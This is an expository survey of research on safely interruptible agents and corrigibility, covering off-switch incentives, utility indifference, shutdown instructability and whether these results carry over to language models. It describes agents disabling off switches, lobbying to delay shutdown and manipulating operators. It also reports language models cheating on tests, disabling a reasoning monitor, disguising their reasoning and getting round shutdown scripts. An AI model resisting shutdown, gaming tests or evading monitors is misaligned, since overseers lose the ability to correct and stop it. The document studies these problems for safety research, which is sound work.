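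**Reward maximisation.** The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

These are the rewards that the agent actually receives, after any modifications. Evolution strategies learn from these rewards by trying many variations of a whole policy and moving towards the ones that earned more, without using any information about individual states or actions. By Proposition 1, a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the environment with the modifications included. In the two-state example, with θ close to 1, always moving on earns 1.33 and staying earns 1.8, so the agent stays where nobody interrupts it.

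**Bellman optimality.** The agent looks for estimates that satisfy the following equation, and then chooses the action with the highest estimate in each state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′]

E is the average over the possible next states s′. P_A doesn't appear in the equation, so it can't affect the solution. The resulting policy is therefore optimal for the unmodified environment (Proposition 2). Langlois and Everitt consider this one of their more significant results, although it takes only a sentence to prove. Q-learning has the objective given by this equation.

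**Policy value.** Here the agent's estimates describe its own policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Again, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate in each state. But this equation is ambiguous when something modifies the agent's actions, because the next action a′ could come from either policy.

In the *virtual* form, a′ comes from π, so the equation is the same as in an ordinary MDP, where a policy that always picks the best action according to its own correct estimates is optimal. By Proposition 3, this form has the same solutions as Bellman optimality, so the agent again ignores the modifications.

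In the *empirical* form, a′ comes from P_A. By Proposition 4, the estimates for any given policy are then the true values of what the agent carries out. Q(s, a) is the return the agent should expect if it executes a now and the modifications continue afterwards. But the agent chooses between actions as if it were certain to execute the one it picks, so it accounts for modifications to its future actions but not to its present one.

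### Two ways to avoid an override

This last distinction matters because an agent can avoid modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where they hinder it less, for instance by pressing the button in the warehouse. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent can also shape its policy so that it doesn't trigger modifications, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. They mention an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter on its actions.

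| Objective | Can favour states with fewer overrides | Can shape the policy to escape an override |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward maximisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | No | No |
| Policy value, virtual | No | No |
| Policy value, empirical | Yes | No |

An experiment in the paper's appendix isolates the second kind of incentive. The agent makes a single choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tends to execute the actions that the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa put all their probability on the best action and averaged a reward of −0.46. An evolution strategy put 65 per cent on the worst action and only 2 per cent on the best, and averaged 0.55. Empirical Sarsa couldn't learn to favour the worst action, because doing so requires the agent to detect what happens to its present action.

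### When there is no solution

The empirical form of policy value has a further problem, which is that sometimes no policy satisfies it. Langlois and Everitt's example has one state with three actions and a discount factor of 0.9:

- Action 1 is worth 2.
- Action 2 is worth −2.
- Action 3 earns 1 and returns the agent to the same state.
- If the policy picks action 3 with certainty, the environment executes action 2 instead.

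Action 2 is never the best choice, so the agent has to choose between actions 1 and 3. Suppose it picks action 3 with probability α and action 1 otherwise. As long as α is below 1, nothing modifies its actions, and action 3 is worth:

2 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.9α)

This is 2.8 when α is 0 and 3.45 when α is 0.5. It is always more than the 2 points for action 1, so the agent should pick action 3 every time. But then the modification applies, and action 3 is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. The agent should therefore switch to action 1, but that makes action 3 look better again, so no policy picks the best action according to its own estimates.

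(The printed proof has a different formula for the value of action 3, and it names action 2 as the best choice when α is 1. Neither slip affects the conclusion.)

An agent that maximises reward has no such difficulty finding a good policy. It can pick action 3 with 99 per cent probability, which avoids the modification and earns 9.27 on average.

Ordinary interruptions don't cause this problem, because the chance of an override depends on the state and not on the agent's policy. Orseau and Armstrong had already proved that Sarsa's estimates converge in that case.

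### From objectives to algorithms

The four propositions describe finished policies, and an algorithm might never reach one. Langlois and Everitt therefore prove a general convergence theorem for any learner with a table and a target of this form:

R + γ × Q(S′, A′)

Here S′ is the next state, and A′ is an action that the learner selects by some rule. The theorem requires this rule to settle down over time and the learning rates to meet the same conditions as in 2016. There must also be a set of estimates that the average update leaves unchanged. The learner then converges to those estimates with probability 1. Three further theorems apply this to particular rules:

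- **Theorem 6, Q-learning.** A′ is the action with the highest estimate. The estimates converge to the optimal values of the unmodified task.
- **Theorem 7, Virtual Sarsa.** The algorithm draws A′ from the agent's own policy π, as Safe Sarsa does. The estimates converge to the same values as Q-learning's, provided the policy becomes greedy.
- **Theorem 8, Empirical Sarsa.** A′ is the action that the agent executes next, as in ordinary Sarsa. The estimates converge to the empirical policy values, provided the equations have a solution.

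All three theorems assume endless exploration, as the 2016 theorems do, but Langlois and Everitt don't provide a schedule that ensures it. Although their theorems cover many more kinds of modification than the 2016 paper, a designer who wants a reliable off switch still has to work out how quickly θ can rise.

### The same tests with four algorithms

Langlois and Everitt ran Q-learning, both forms of Sarsa and an evolution strategy, UH-CMA-ES, in the off-switch and whisky environments. In the original off-switch environment, whether the agent can move depends on whether an interruption has already begun, which can't be determined from its position alone. Before the experiments, they added a cell below the corridor, among other changes. The first interruption moves the agent to this cell, and every later one keeps it there.

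They also shrank the whisky grid from 6 × 3 cells to 4 × 2 to make learning easier. They made the drunk agent's random moves lead away from the coin 80 per cent of the time, because random moves lose less reward on a small grid.

The next table shows, for each algorithm, whether the trained agent was more likely to move towards the button or the whisky at its first opportunity.

| Algorithm | Objective | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
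| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Policy value, virtual | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Policy value, empirical | Yes | No |
| UH-CMA-ES | Reward maximisation | Yes | No |

The published plots show 15 runs for each algorithm, and the table in the paper gives the training length as 100 million steps. (The appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps, so one of the two descriptions must be out of date.)

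The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is less certain than the others. The agent's average probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training, and individual runs went back and forth between the two routes. Langlois and Everitt think the cause was probably the learning rate, which they fixed at 0.1 in this environment because the usual shrinking rate made learning extremely slow. Theorem 7 doesn't cover a fixed rate, so the fluctuations don't contradict it. But they suggest that it can be hard to train an agent to behave as the theorem guarantees.

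In a third experiment, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act. Only the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and then exploit a flaw in the reward function.

### Ignoring the switch and ignoring the damage

None of the four algorithms does what the designers want in both environments. An interruption and a bottle of whisky both make the agent's executed actions differ from the ones it chose. An algorithm that ignores this difference leaves the off switch alone but drinks the whisky, while one that accounts for it avoids both the interruption and the whisky. The learner cannot tell that people want the interruption to change its actions but don't want the whisky to.

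The designers can make a Q-learner ignore interruptions and avoid the whisky by changing how they record its actions. For every interruption, they record the action the agent executed. When the whisky causes a random move, they record the action the agent had chosen.

Langlois and Everitt point out that this solution works only if the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state. If a supervisor's decision depends on what the agent would do in other states, no method of recording can turn it into an ordinary feature of the environment.

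The designers also need to know the cause of each discrepancy. If a robot's arm stays still when its policy told it to move, the software has to determine whether an operator stopped the arm or a motor failed. Mistaking an operator's command for a motor fault teaches the robot to avoid operators, while the opposite mistake teaches it nothing about protecting its motors.

### What the correction changes

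Orseau and Armstrong had described a "dichotomy" between off-policy and on-policy algorithms, and had attributed Sarsa's failure to its learning on-policy. According to Langlois and Everitt, the division is "not predictive". Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa ignores interruptions, while the other two respond to them in different ways. How an algorithm responds depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit.

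This disagreement is partly about what "off-policy" means. The 2016 paper calls an algorithm off-policy if it can learn the optimal policy while following a different one. By that definition, Safe Sarsa is off-policy whenever people interrupt it, because it follows the interruptible policy while learning about the base policy, and the original explanation still holds. Langlois and Everitt call the same method on-policy because its next action comes from the policy the agent chose, even if the agent never carries that action out.

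Their account is still more useful. To say whether Safe Sarsa is off-policy, one must first decide which of its two policies counts as the agent's own, and the answer depends on what one already knows about its update rule. The objective can be read directly from that rule. The objective also explains why Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy behaved differently in the three-action experiment, while the on-policy label does not.

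The 2016 theorems don't depend on the explanation, and all of them remain valid. The 2021 paper extends the results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa to modifications that depend on the agent's whole policy.

It also partly answers a question that Orseau and Armstrong had left open, about methods that search for a policy directly. By Proposition 1, a successful search that ranks whole policies by the reward they earn will find the int-optimal policy, and Theorem 8 of the 2016 paper shows that this policy isn't safely interruptible in general. Sarsa could be made safely interruptible by changing only the next action in its target, but an evolution strategy has no such target, so it can't be fixed in the same way.

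Langlois and Everitt also consider the argument that capable agents will resist shutdown, which assumes that reinforcement learning always produces agents that maximise reward. They cite Omohundro for this assumption. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa don't produce such agents when something modifies the agents' actions, and the agents keep choosing plans that fail in practice. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could deliberately use agents' failure to account for modifications to make them easier to control. The drawback is that an agent can't adapt to a modification it ignores, as when the warehouse robot kept driving out into the rain.

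Policy-gradient methods don't fit into any of the three categories. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, in the experiment with three actions. It divided its probability almost equally between the actions worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54 on average, less than any of the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt state that it behaves differently from all the algorithms they analyse, and leave a precise description to later work.

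So no theorem explains the 2017 result for A2C. A2C probably pressed the button because it learns from the rewards of the next five steps it actually takes, so the points it loses while an interruption holds it count against entering the corridor. But this would explain only one result in one small grid. It doesn't establish what policy-gradient methods, which developers also use to train language models, will learn from interruptions in general.

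## 2019–2026: What an indifferent agent can still do wrong, and whether the result covers current AI systems

The correction that Soares and colleagues studied in 2015 had two known faults. It gave a planning agent a reason to "manage the news" and no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman tried to fix both faults and tested the fixes on a simulated agent with an exact model of its small world.

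### A correction calculated after the press

The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car is always worth 1 point. A petrol car is worth 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 points afterwards. People press the button at the end of step 6 unless the agent lobbies to delay them. In a step when it lobbies, the agent has time to build only nine petrol cars.

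Without discounting, an agent that never lobbies earns 6 × 20 = 120 points from petrol cars and 19 × 10 = 190 from electric cars, or 310 in total. Each step of delay replaces ten electric cars with ten petrol cars, a gain of 10 points. If one round of lobbying delays the button press by 0.6 steps, the agent gains 6 points and loses 2, so it lobbies. In some of Holtman's simulations, an agent with enough influence delayed the button press until the factory closed.

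Holtman's balancing term is a single payment at the moment after the press:

[value of carrying on with the old goal] − [value of the new goal]

Both values start from the agent's actual situation. After a press at step 6, the agent would have earned 19 × 20 = 380 points over the remaining steps under the old goal and earns 190 under the new one. It therefore receives 190 points to make up the difference, for a total of 120 + 190 + 190 = 500. If the press comes one step later, the total is 140 + 180 + 180 = 500. The timing of the press no longer affects the total, and lobbying only loses the agent 2 points. The corrected agent didn't lobby at any level of influence Holtman tried.

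Like the device that adjusts Bob's reward on his way to Tower Bridge, Holtman's correction avoids both dividing by zero and managing the news. Holtman checked this by simulating the bet with the mechanical arm. The agent could bet one step's production on a chance of doubling it, and the arm pressed the button if the agent lost. With a correction modelled on the one from 2015, the agent took the bet even at a 30 per cent chance of winning, whereas with Holtman's it turned down any bet with less than an even chance.

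The balancing term doesn't help with the maintenance problem. In another simulation, some process will destroy the factory's ability to build electric cars at step 10, and the agent can prevent this at step 3 by building one car fewer. The agent doesn't do this, because it plans as if people will never press the button and it will never need to build electric cars. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 points for any step at which the agent, if switched to the new goal, could earn less than a set minimum. With this penalty, the agent gives up the car. The penalty applies whether or not anybody has pressed the button, so it doesn't bring back the lobbying. But above the minimum, the agent still gives no weight to how well it will do after a press.

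### When the balancing term fails

Holtman proved that the corrected agent pursues the old goal before a press, apart from the penalty, and the new goal afterwards, under three conditions:

1. The agent can keep its reward function intact, and always does.
2. The rewards don't depend on which reward function the agent has.
3. The rest of the world behaves in the same way whichever reward function the agent has.

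The first condition fails if somebody offers the agent enough to give up its balancing term. In the simulation, a magical cat offers extra petrol cars for deleting the term. The agent accepts six cars, and its successor goes back to lobbying. Adding a penalty of 10,000 points for changing the reward function raises the number of cars it requires to 5,006. Holtman warns against just making the penalty larger, because the agent might then devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes, and anyone could extort cars from it by threatening to alter the function.

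A failure of the third condition has a stranger result, which Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. The balancing term subtracts the reward that an agent with only the new goal would get. Suppose the real agent builds a detector that slows down electric car production whenever it finds an agent with exactly that goal. The real agent never sets off the detector, because its reward function contains both goals and the balancing term, but the agent imagined in the calculation does. If this cuts the new goal's calculated value from 190 to 90, the balancing term rises by 100 points, and the real agent has a reason to make people press the button early. Holtman found this while trying to complete the proof without the third condition, and then designed a more complicated balancing term that needs only a version of the first condition.

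Two limits remain even when all the conditions hold. First, the agent is indifferent to the button only as long as its ordinary work gives it no reason to interfere with the button. If disabling the button would raise production by 1 per cent, the agent may disable it, so Holtman relies on designers to make disabling it take a lot of resources. Second, the agent can invest in improvements it knows it will never use. In step 6, it stops production to improve the petrol line, although it knows that people are about to press the button. Holtman later described an agent that provably met all the requirements but still did some lobbying for other reasons.

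In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) describes a more basic restriction, which is that the 2016 method works only if the states leave out the agent and the shutdown signals. Hudson says a 2020 version of Holtman's method has a similar problem. This seems too strong a claim about the 2016 theorems, since Orseau and Armstrong allow the signal to be part of the agent's history and leave out only the code that carries out the override. Holtman's 2019 model includes the agent's reward function in the state of the world, and its third condition is the part closest to the restriction Hudson describes.

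### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent that doesn't try to sway people's decision to press the button may still leave them too badly informed to know when to press it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a controllable agent partly as one that avoids this. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might talk users out of leaving, or open a new window after they close the old one.

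They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three requirements:

- **Obedience.** If a person asks the agent to shut down, it does so with certainty, and so do any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** The agent makes sure that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information the person has, shutting down would be better than letting it continue. The person may also ask more often than necessary.
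- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down does no harm on average, compared with a neutral outcome that counts as 0.

Without caution, an agent could satisfy vigilance and obedience and still do harm. Suppose letting the agent continue is worth −6 to a person, but the agent has taken over the power supply, so that shutting it down is worth −20. A vigilant person then has no reason to ask for shutdown, so the agent can keep running without disobeying.

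Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three requirements gives people an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The expected utility is therefore at least that of shutting down, which the caution requirement guarantees is at least 0.

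The guarantee still allows some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as those people are better off overall. Carey and Everitt accept this because their definition concerns an agent's behavior and its consequences, which outsiders can test more easily than the agent's intentions.

Carey and Everitt also explain why it isn't enough for an agent to shut down when people would want it to. The chatbot could manipulate its users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they ask, so that they get the right result. But if they came to care about having their instructions followed, they would be worse off than with no chatbot. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together protect people against such changes of mind, as long as the changes don't make people less vigilant.

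### How the two forms of indifference do

Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference, in its 2015 form, meets a weaker version of their definition, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually arise. The result depends on four conditions. The best way to do the normal job, assuming no shutdown, must keep people vigilant and leave the agent able to obey. The agent must never be certain what people will ask, and shutdown must be harmless whatever the agent does. Designers would want the method itself to provide much of what these conditions require.

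*Causal indifference*, which they credit to Jessica Taylor, needs less. The agent imagines two worlds, one where an outside force has set the button to "continue" and one where it has set the button to "shut down". It scores each plan by adding how well the plan does the normal job in the first world to how well it shuts the agent down in the second. Since the agent's actions can't affect the button in either world, it gains nothing by trying to influence a press, but it has to be ready for both settings.

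The software for the building site shows the difference:

| | Safe software | Unsafe software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal work, no press | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Score under utility indifference | 9.99 | 10 |
| Score under causal indifference | 9.99 | −990 |

The causally indifferent agent writes the safe software. It also avoids managing the news, because setting a button to "continue" doesn't prevent an accident. In the earlier choice between plans, it values the normal work at the true averages, 5 under the risky plan and 9 under the safe one.

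Neither method makes the agent keep people informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an AI first decides whether to manipulate its operator and then whether to shut down. The operator is as likely to want shutdown as not. An operator who wants it always asks for it, unless the AI has manipulated them, in which case they sometimes fail to ask. The designers' reward function gives the AI a little extra reward for manipulation.

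The utility-indifferent agent manipulates the operator and then does exactly what the operator asks. When the operator wanted a shutdown but failed to ask for one, the result is worth −4 to them. On average, the agent's policy is worth −0.25, which is worse than shutting down. The causally indifferent agent behaves the same way, and both are indifferent to the button. They manipulate the operator for the extra reward, and the operator's failure to ask for a shutdown is a side effect.

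By the same standard, the 2016 scheme provides obedience through the override, once θ is close enough to 1, but it has no counterpart to vigilance or caution. A safely interruptible robot can hide a fault from its operator if the most rewarding policy includes doing so.

Carey and Everitt suggest treating their three requirements as constraints, so that the agent does its job as well as it can without breaking any of them. This works by definition, but two of the requirements, vigilance and caution, depend on what people really value. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who could write that down could tell the agent to maximise it instead. They therefore offer the requirements mainly as a target for methods that don't need a full account of human values, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans.

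### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson still aims to remove the agent's reason to resist, but without compensating it for what it loses. The method first lets the agent refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty. Each action then has two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. An agent that can refuse without penalty has no reason to give up anything to block the request.

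The designers then replace the agent's goal. For each action, the agent immediately receives:

[predicted value, under the original goal, of taking this action and refusing updates] + [a small bonus if it accepts them]

They also set the discount factor to 0, so the agent optimizes only for this immediate reward. The off-switch test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* can serve as an example, with the route lengths assumed earlier and a bonus of 1.

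| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | −29 | 43 |
| Disable the switch first, refuse | 38 | 38 |
| Disable the switch first, accept | 38 | 39 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If the designers only forbid refusal, it disables the switch. After the change, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

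Armstrong's 2010 correction makes an explosion and a dud equally valuable to an agent that still has a long-term goal. Hudson's agent has already received its reward by the time an update arrives, so it has no long-term goal to protect, and it strictly prefers accepting the update to refusing it. The method also avoids the news problem. In the accident example, refusing a shutdown doesn't undo the accident, so the risky plan is worth 5.

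Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no reason to prevent updates that arrive through the channels the designers chose. This holds for almost any original goal that doesn't place a value on the agent's goals themselves. If an action's results don't depend on the goal behind it, a condition close to Holtman's third, the agent also achieves the original goal as well as before, up to the first request for an update. No other goal that makes the agent accept updates can do better. A further result covers cases where people interrupt an action partway through.

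Some old problems remain, because the agent still chooses its actions as if it were going to refuse shutdown. It starts the two-hour job even when a shutdown is an hour away. The warehouse robot cuts the cable to the operator's transmitter if doing so saves a second, because the predicted value includes that second. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block a shutdown as an unintended side effect, and that the method does not strictly discourage an action that prevents updates without any loss to the agent. An extension of the method penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist updates, but it assumes that the designers can list the actions that create such agents.

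A real agent also has to learn the predicted values. To learn what refusing leads to, it needs experience of refusing, so Hudson suggests letting accepted updates take effect only some of the time during training. This has the same purpose and drawback as keeping θ below 1 in the 2016 scheme.

Hudson tested the method in two small grids. In the first, the agent could disable two kinds of shutdown signal and was meant to disable only the unauthorised kind. Agents with the new goal usually did this, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In the second, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did about as well as those trained with Hudson's method, except that they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to seek an update.

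In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found them planning to cheat.

| Goal stated in the prompt | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, told how to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
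| Hudson's version of the goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models cheated just as often with the new goal, as expected, since the method doesn't change the original task. The drop in resistance is large, but it comes from describing the goal in a prompt. This is evidence that these models can follow such a description, but much weaker evidence of what a model would learn from being trained on these rewards.

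### Ranking goals instead of balancing them

Another approach gives up on indifference and makes the agent care about its switch more than about its work. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's decision instead of acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Leave the off switch as likely to work as before.
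3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five goals, with weights so far apart that a gain on a lower goal can't make up for a failure on a higher one. For instance, if the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10 points, lying must lower the agent's total by more than the 20 points it could gain on the task plus anything it could gain on the fourth goal.

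Nayebi proves that in a single decision the best policy for such an agent always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and has the least possible impact, and only then does the task as well as it can. A second theorem extends this to many steps and to agents that create other agents. It allows for small errors in what the agent has learned about each goal and bounds the probability of a violation. The proof that people benefit assumes two of Carey and Everitt's requirements, that people are vigilant and that shutdown is harmless.

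An agent with these priorities would spare the operator's cable however much time it lost. But in the single-decision version, the formula for the second goal penalises any change in the expected chance that the switch works, so the agent is penalised as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. The whole method also depends on the agent learning what each goal means, which Nayebi describes as the remaining challenge.

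Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar conclusion from decision theory. They argue that evading a shutdown instruction should be infinitely worse than any loss on the task, which no ordinary utility function can express. They were responding to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorems about agents' preferences, which are separate from the line of argument that runs from Armstrong to the 2016 paper.

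### A narrower shutdown problem

All these designs aim at agents that people can shut down in any circumstances. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this is the wrong target for anyone worried about human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. People raise the shutdown problem in that debate to answer the objection that somebody could just switch a dangerous AI off. They therefore need to show that it is hard to build a competent agent that shuts down when asked in the circumstances where its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Thorstad would also drop the rule against causing shutdown requests, since an agent about to do great harm perhaps should encourage people to stop it.

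Thorstad argues that Omohundro's argument doesn't establish this narrower claim. Staying on helps an agent achieve most goals, taken singly. But an agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's preferences, could count against resisting shutdown. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. An argument that agents would resist shutdown in those circumstances therefore needs further premises about what they value and how much.

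This is a fair demand on arguments about extinction, but it is less persuasive as advice to designers, because people sometimes ask for a shutdown when they can't tell how bad things will get. An agent that was dependable only in catastrophes would have to recognise a catastrophe, possibly when its operators had not. The problem Orseau and Armstrong studied also never depended on catastrophe, as the warehouse robot shows.

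Thorstad also objects that designs meant to solve the shutdown problem make agents perform worse. Holtman's agent, which improves a petrol line it will never use, is a clear example. Hudson's theorem shows that the new agent loses nothing before the first request, but the comparison is with an agent that can refuse every request.

### Do the 2016 conditions hold for language models?

Benavoli and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a language model to behave as people want. The model writes pairs of answers to the same question, and people choose the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use its predictions as the reward when they fine-tune the first. Nayebi objects that RLHF merges every norm into one learned number, so nothing guarantees that obeying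 the off switch will outweigh doing the task. For an agent that writes code or operates software, developers can also take the reward from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

Orseau and Armstrong proved their theorems for much simpler learners, so we can only infer how far the theorems' conditions carry over to this kind of training. None of the four most important conditions seems to hold.

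The Q-learning theorem assumes that the agent keeps its estimates in a table. For a language model, the state is roughly the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten fragments, so no table could hold them. A neural network has to generalise from one text to another, and what it learns from an interruption in one situation can change its behaviour in others. Rainbow's result in the off-switch test suggests that this need not invalidate the guarantee, but the result comes from one network in one small grid.

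The theorem also requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. A language model's training is finite and reaches almost none of the possible states even twice. A model that picks its words at random, according to their probabilities, keeps a small chance of taking an unusual action. But training reduces that chance for actions that have earned little reward, and no schedule like the one in Proposition 11 keeps it high enough.

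Recording the executed action is the easiest condition to meet, but it may not help. Suppose an operator replaces one of an agent's commands with "stop", and the agent receives little reward as a result. A Q-learner can safely record "stop" as its own action, whereas a policy-gradient method that did so would make the agent less likely to choose "stop" in future. The developers could leave the forced command out of the update, but the low reward would still count against the agent's earlier choices, as in Sarsa.

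Q-learning's target ignores interruptions, but training that scores a finished answer or a completed task uses the reward the agent received, including the effects of any override. In the two-state example, such training should therefore favour staying in s1. This is consistent with A2C's behaviour in the off-switch test, although Langlois and Everitt's theorems don't cover policy-gradient methods. A separate network that estimated the reward the agent would get without interruptions might serve the same purpose as Safe Sarsa's target, but this would also need its own proof.

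If people repeatedly override a language-model agent during training, the 2016 theorems don't guarantee that it won't learn to avoid being overridden, and the reasoning behind Sarsa's failure suggests that it might. If nobody overrides it during training, it has no interruptions to learn from, but it can still read in its instructions that a shutdown is coming and plan accordingly. That makes it more like Armstrong's planner than the warehouse robot, though it has no utility function that designers could find and filter.

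Agents that work together make the scheme harder to apply. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that many parties may control such a system, and that stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. One of Perez's examples is a test in July 2026 in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then broke into another company's systems. The 2016 theorems concern a single agent whose every action passes through the designers' override. El Mhamdi and colleagues' extension to several agents still assumes that the designers can override each one.

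In tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, some leading models sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This doesn't refute the theorem, since the models don't meet its conditions and nobody was overriding their actions. The shutdown was a script in their environment, which they could avoid or rewrite. The models that let the script run don't confirm the theorem either, because they may have been following instructions. Thorstad reports that when researchers at DeepMind told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared, so some of it may have come from unclear instructions. To test the theorem on a language model, researchers would have to override its actions throughout training, then compare its choices when left alone with those of a model that nobody had overridden.
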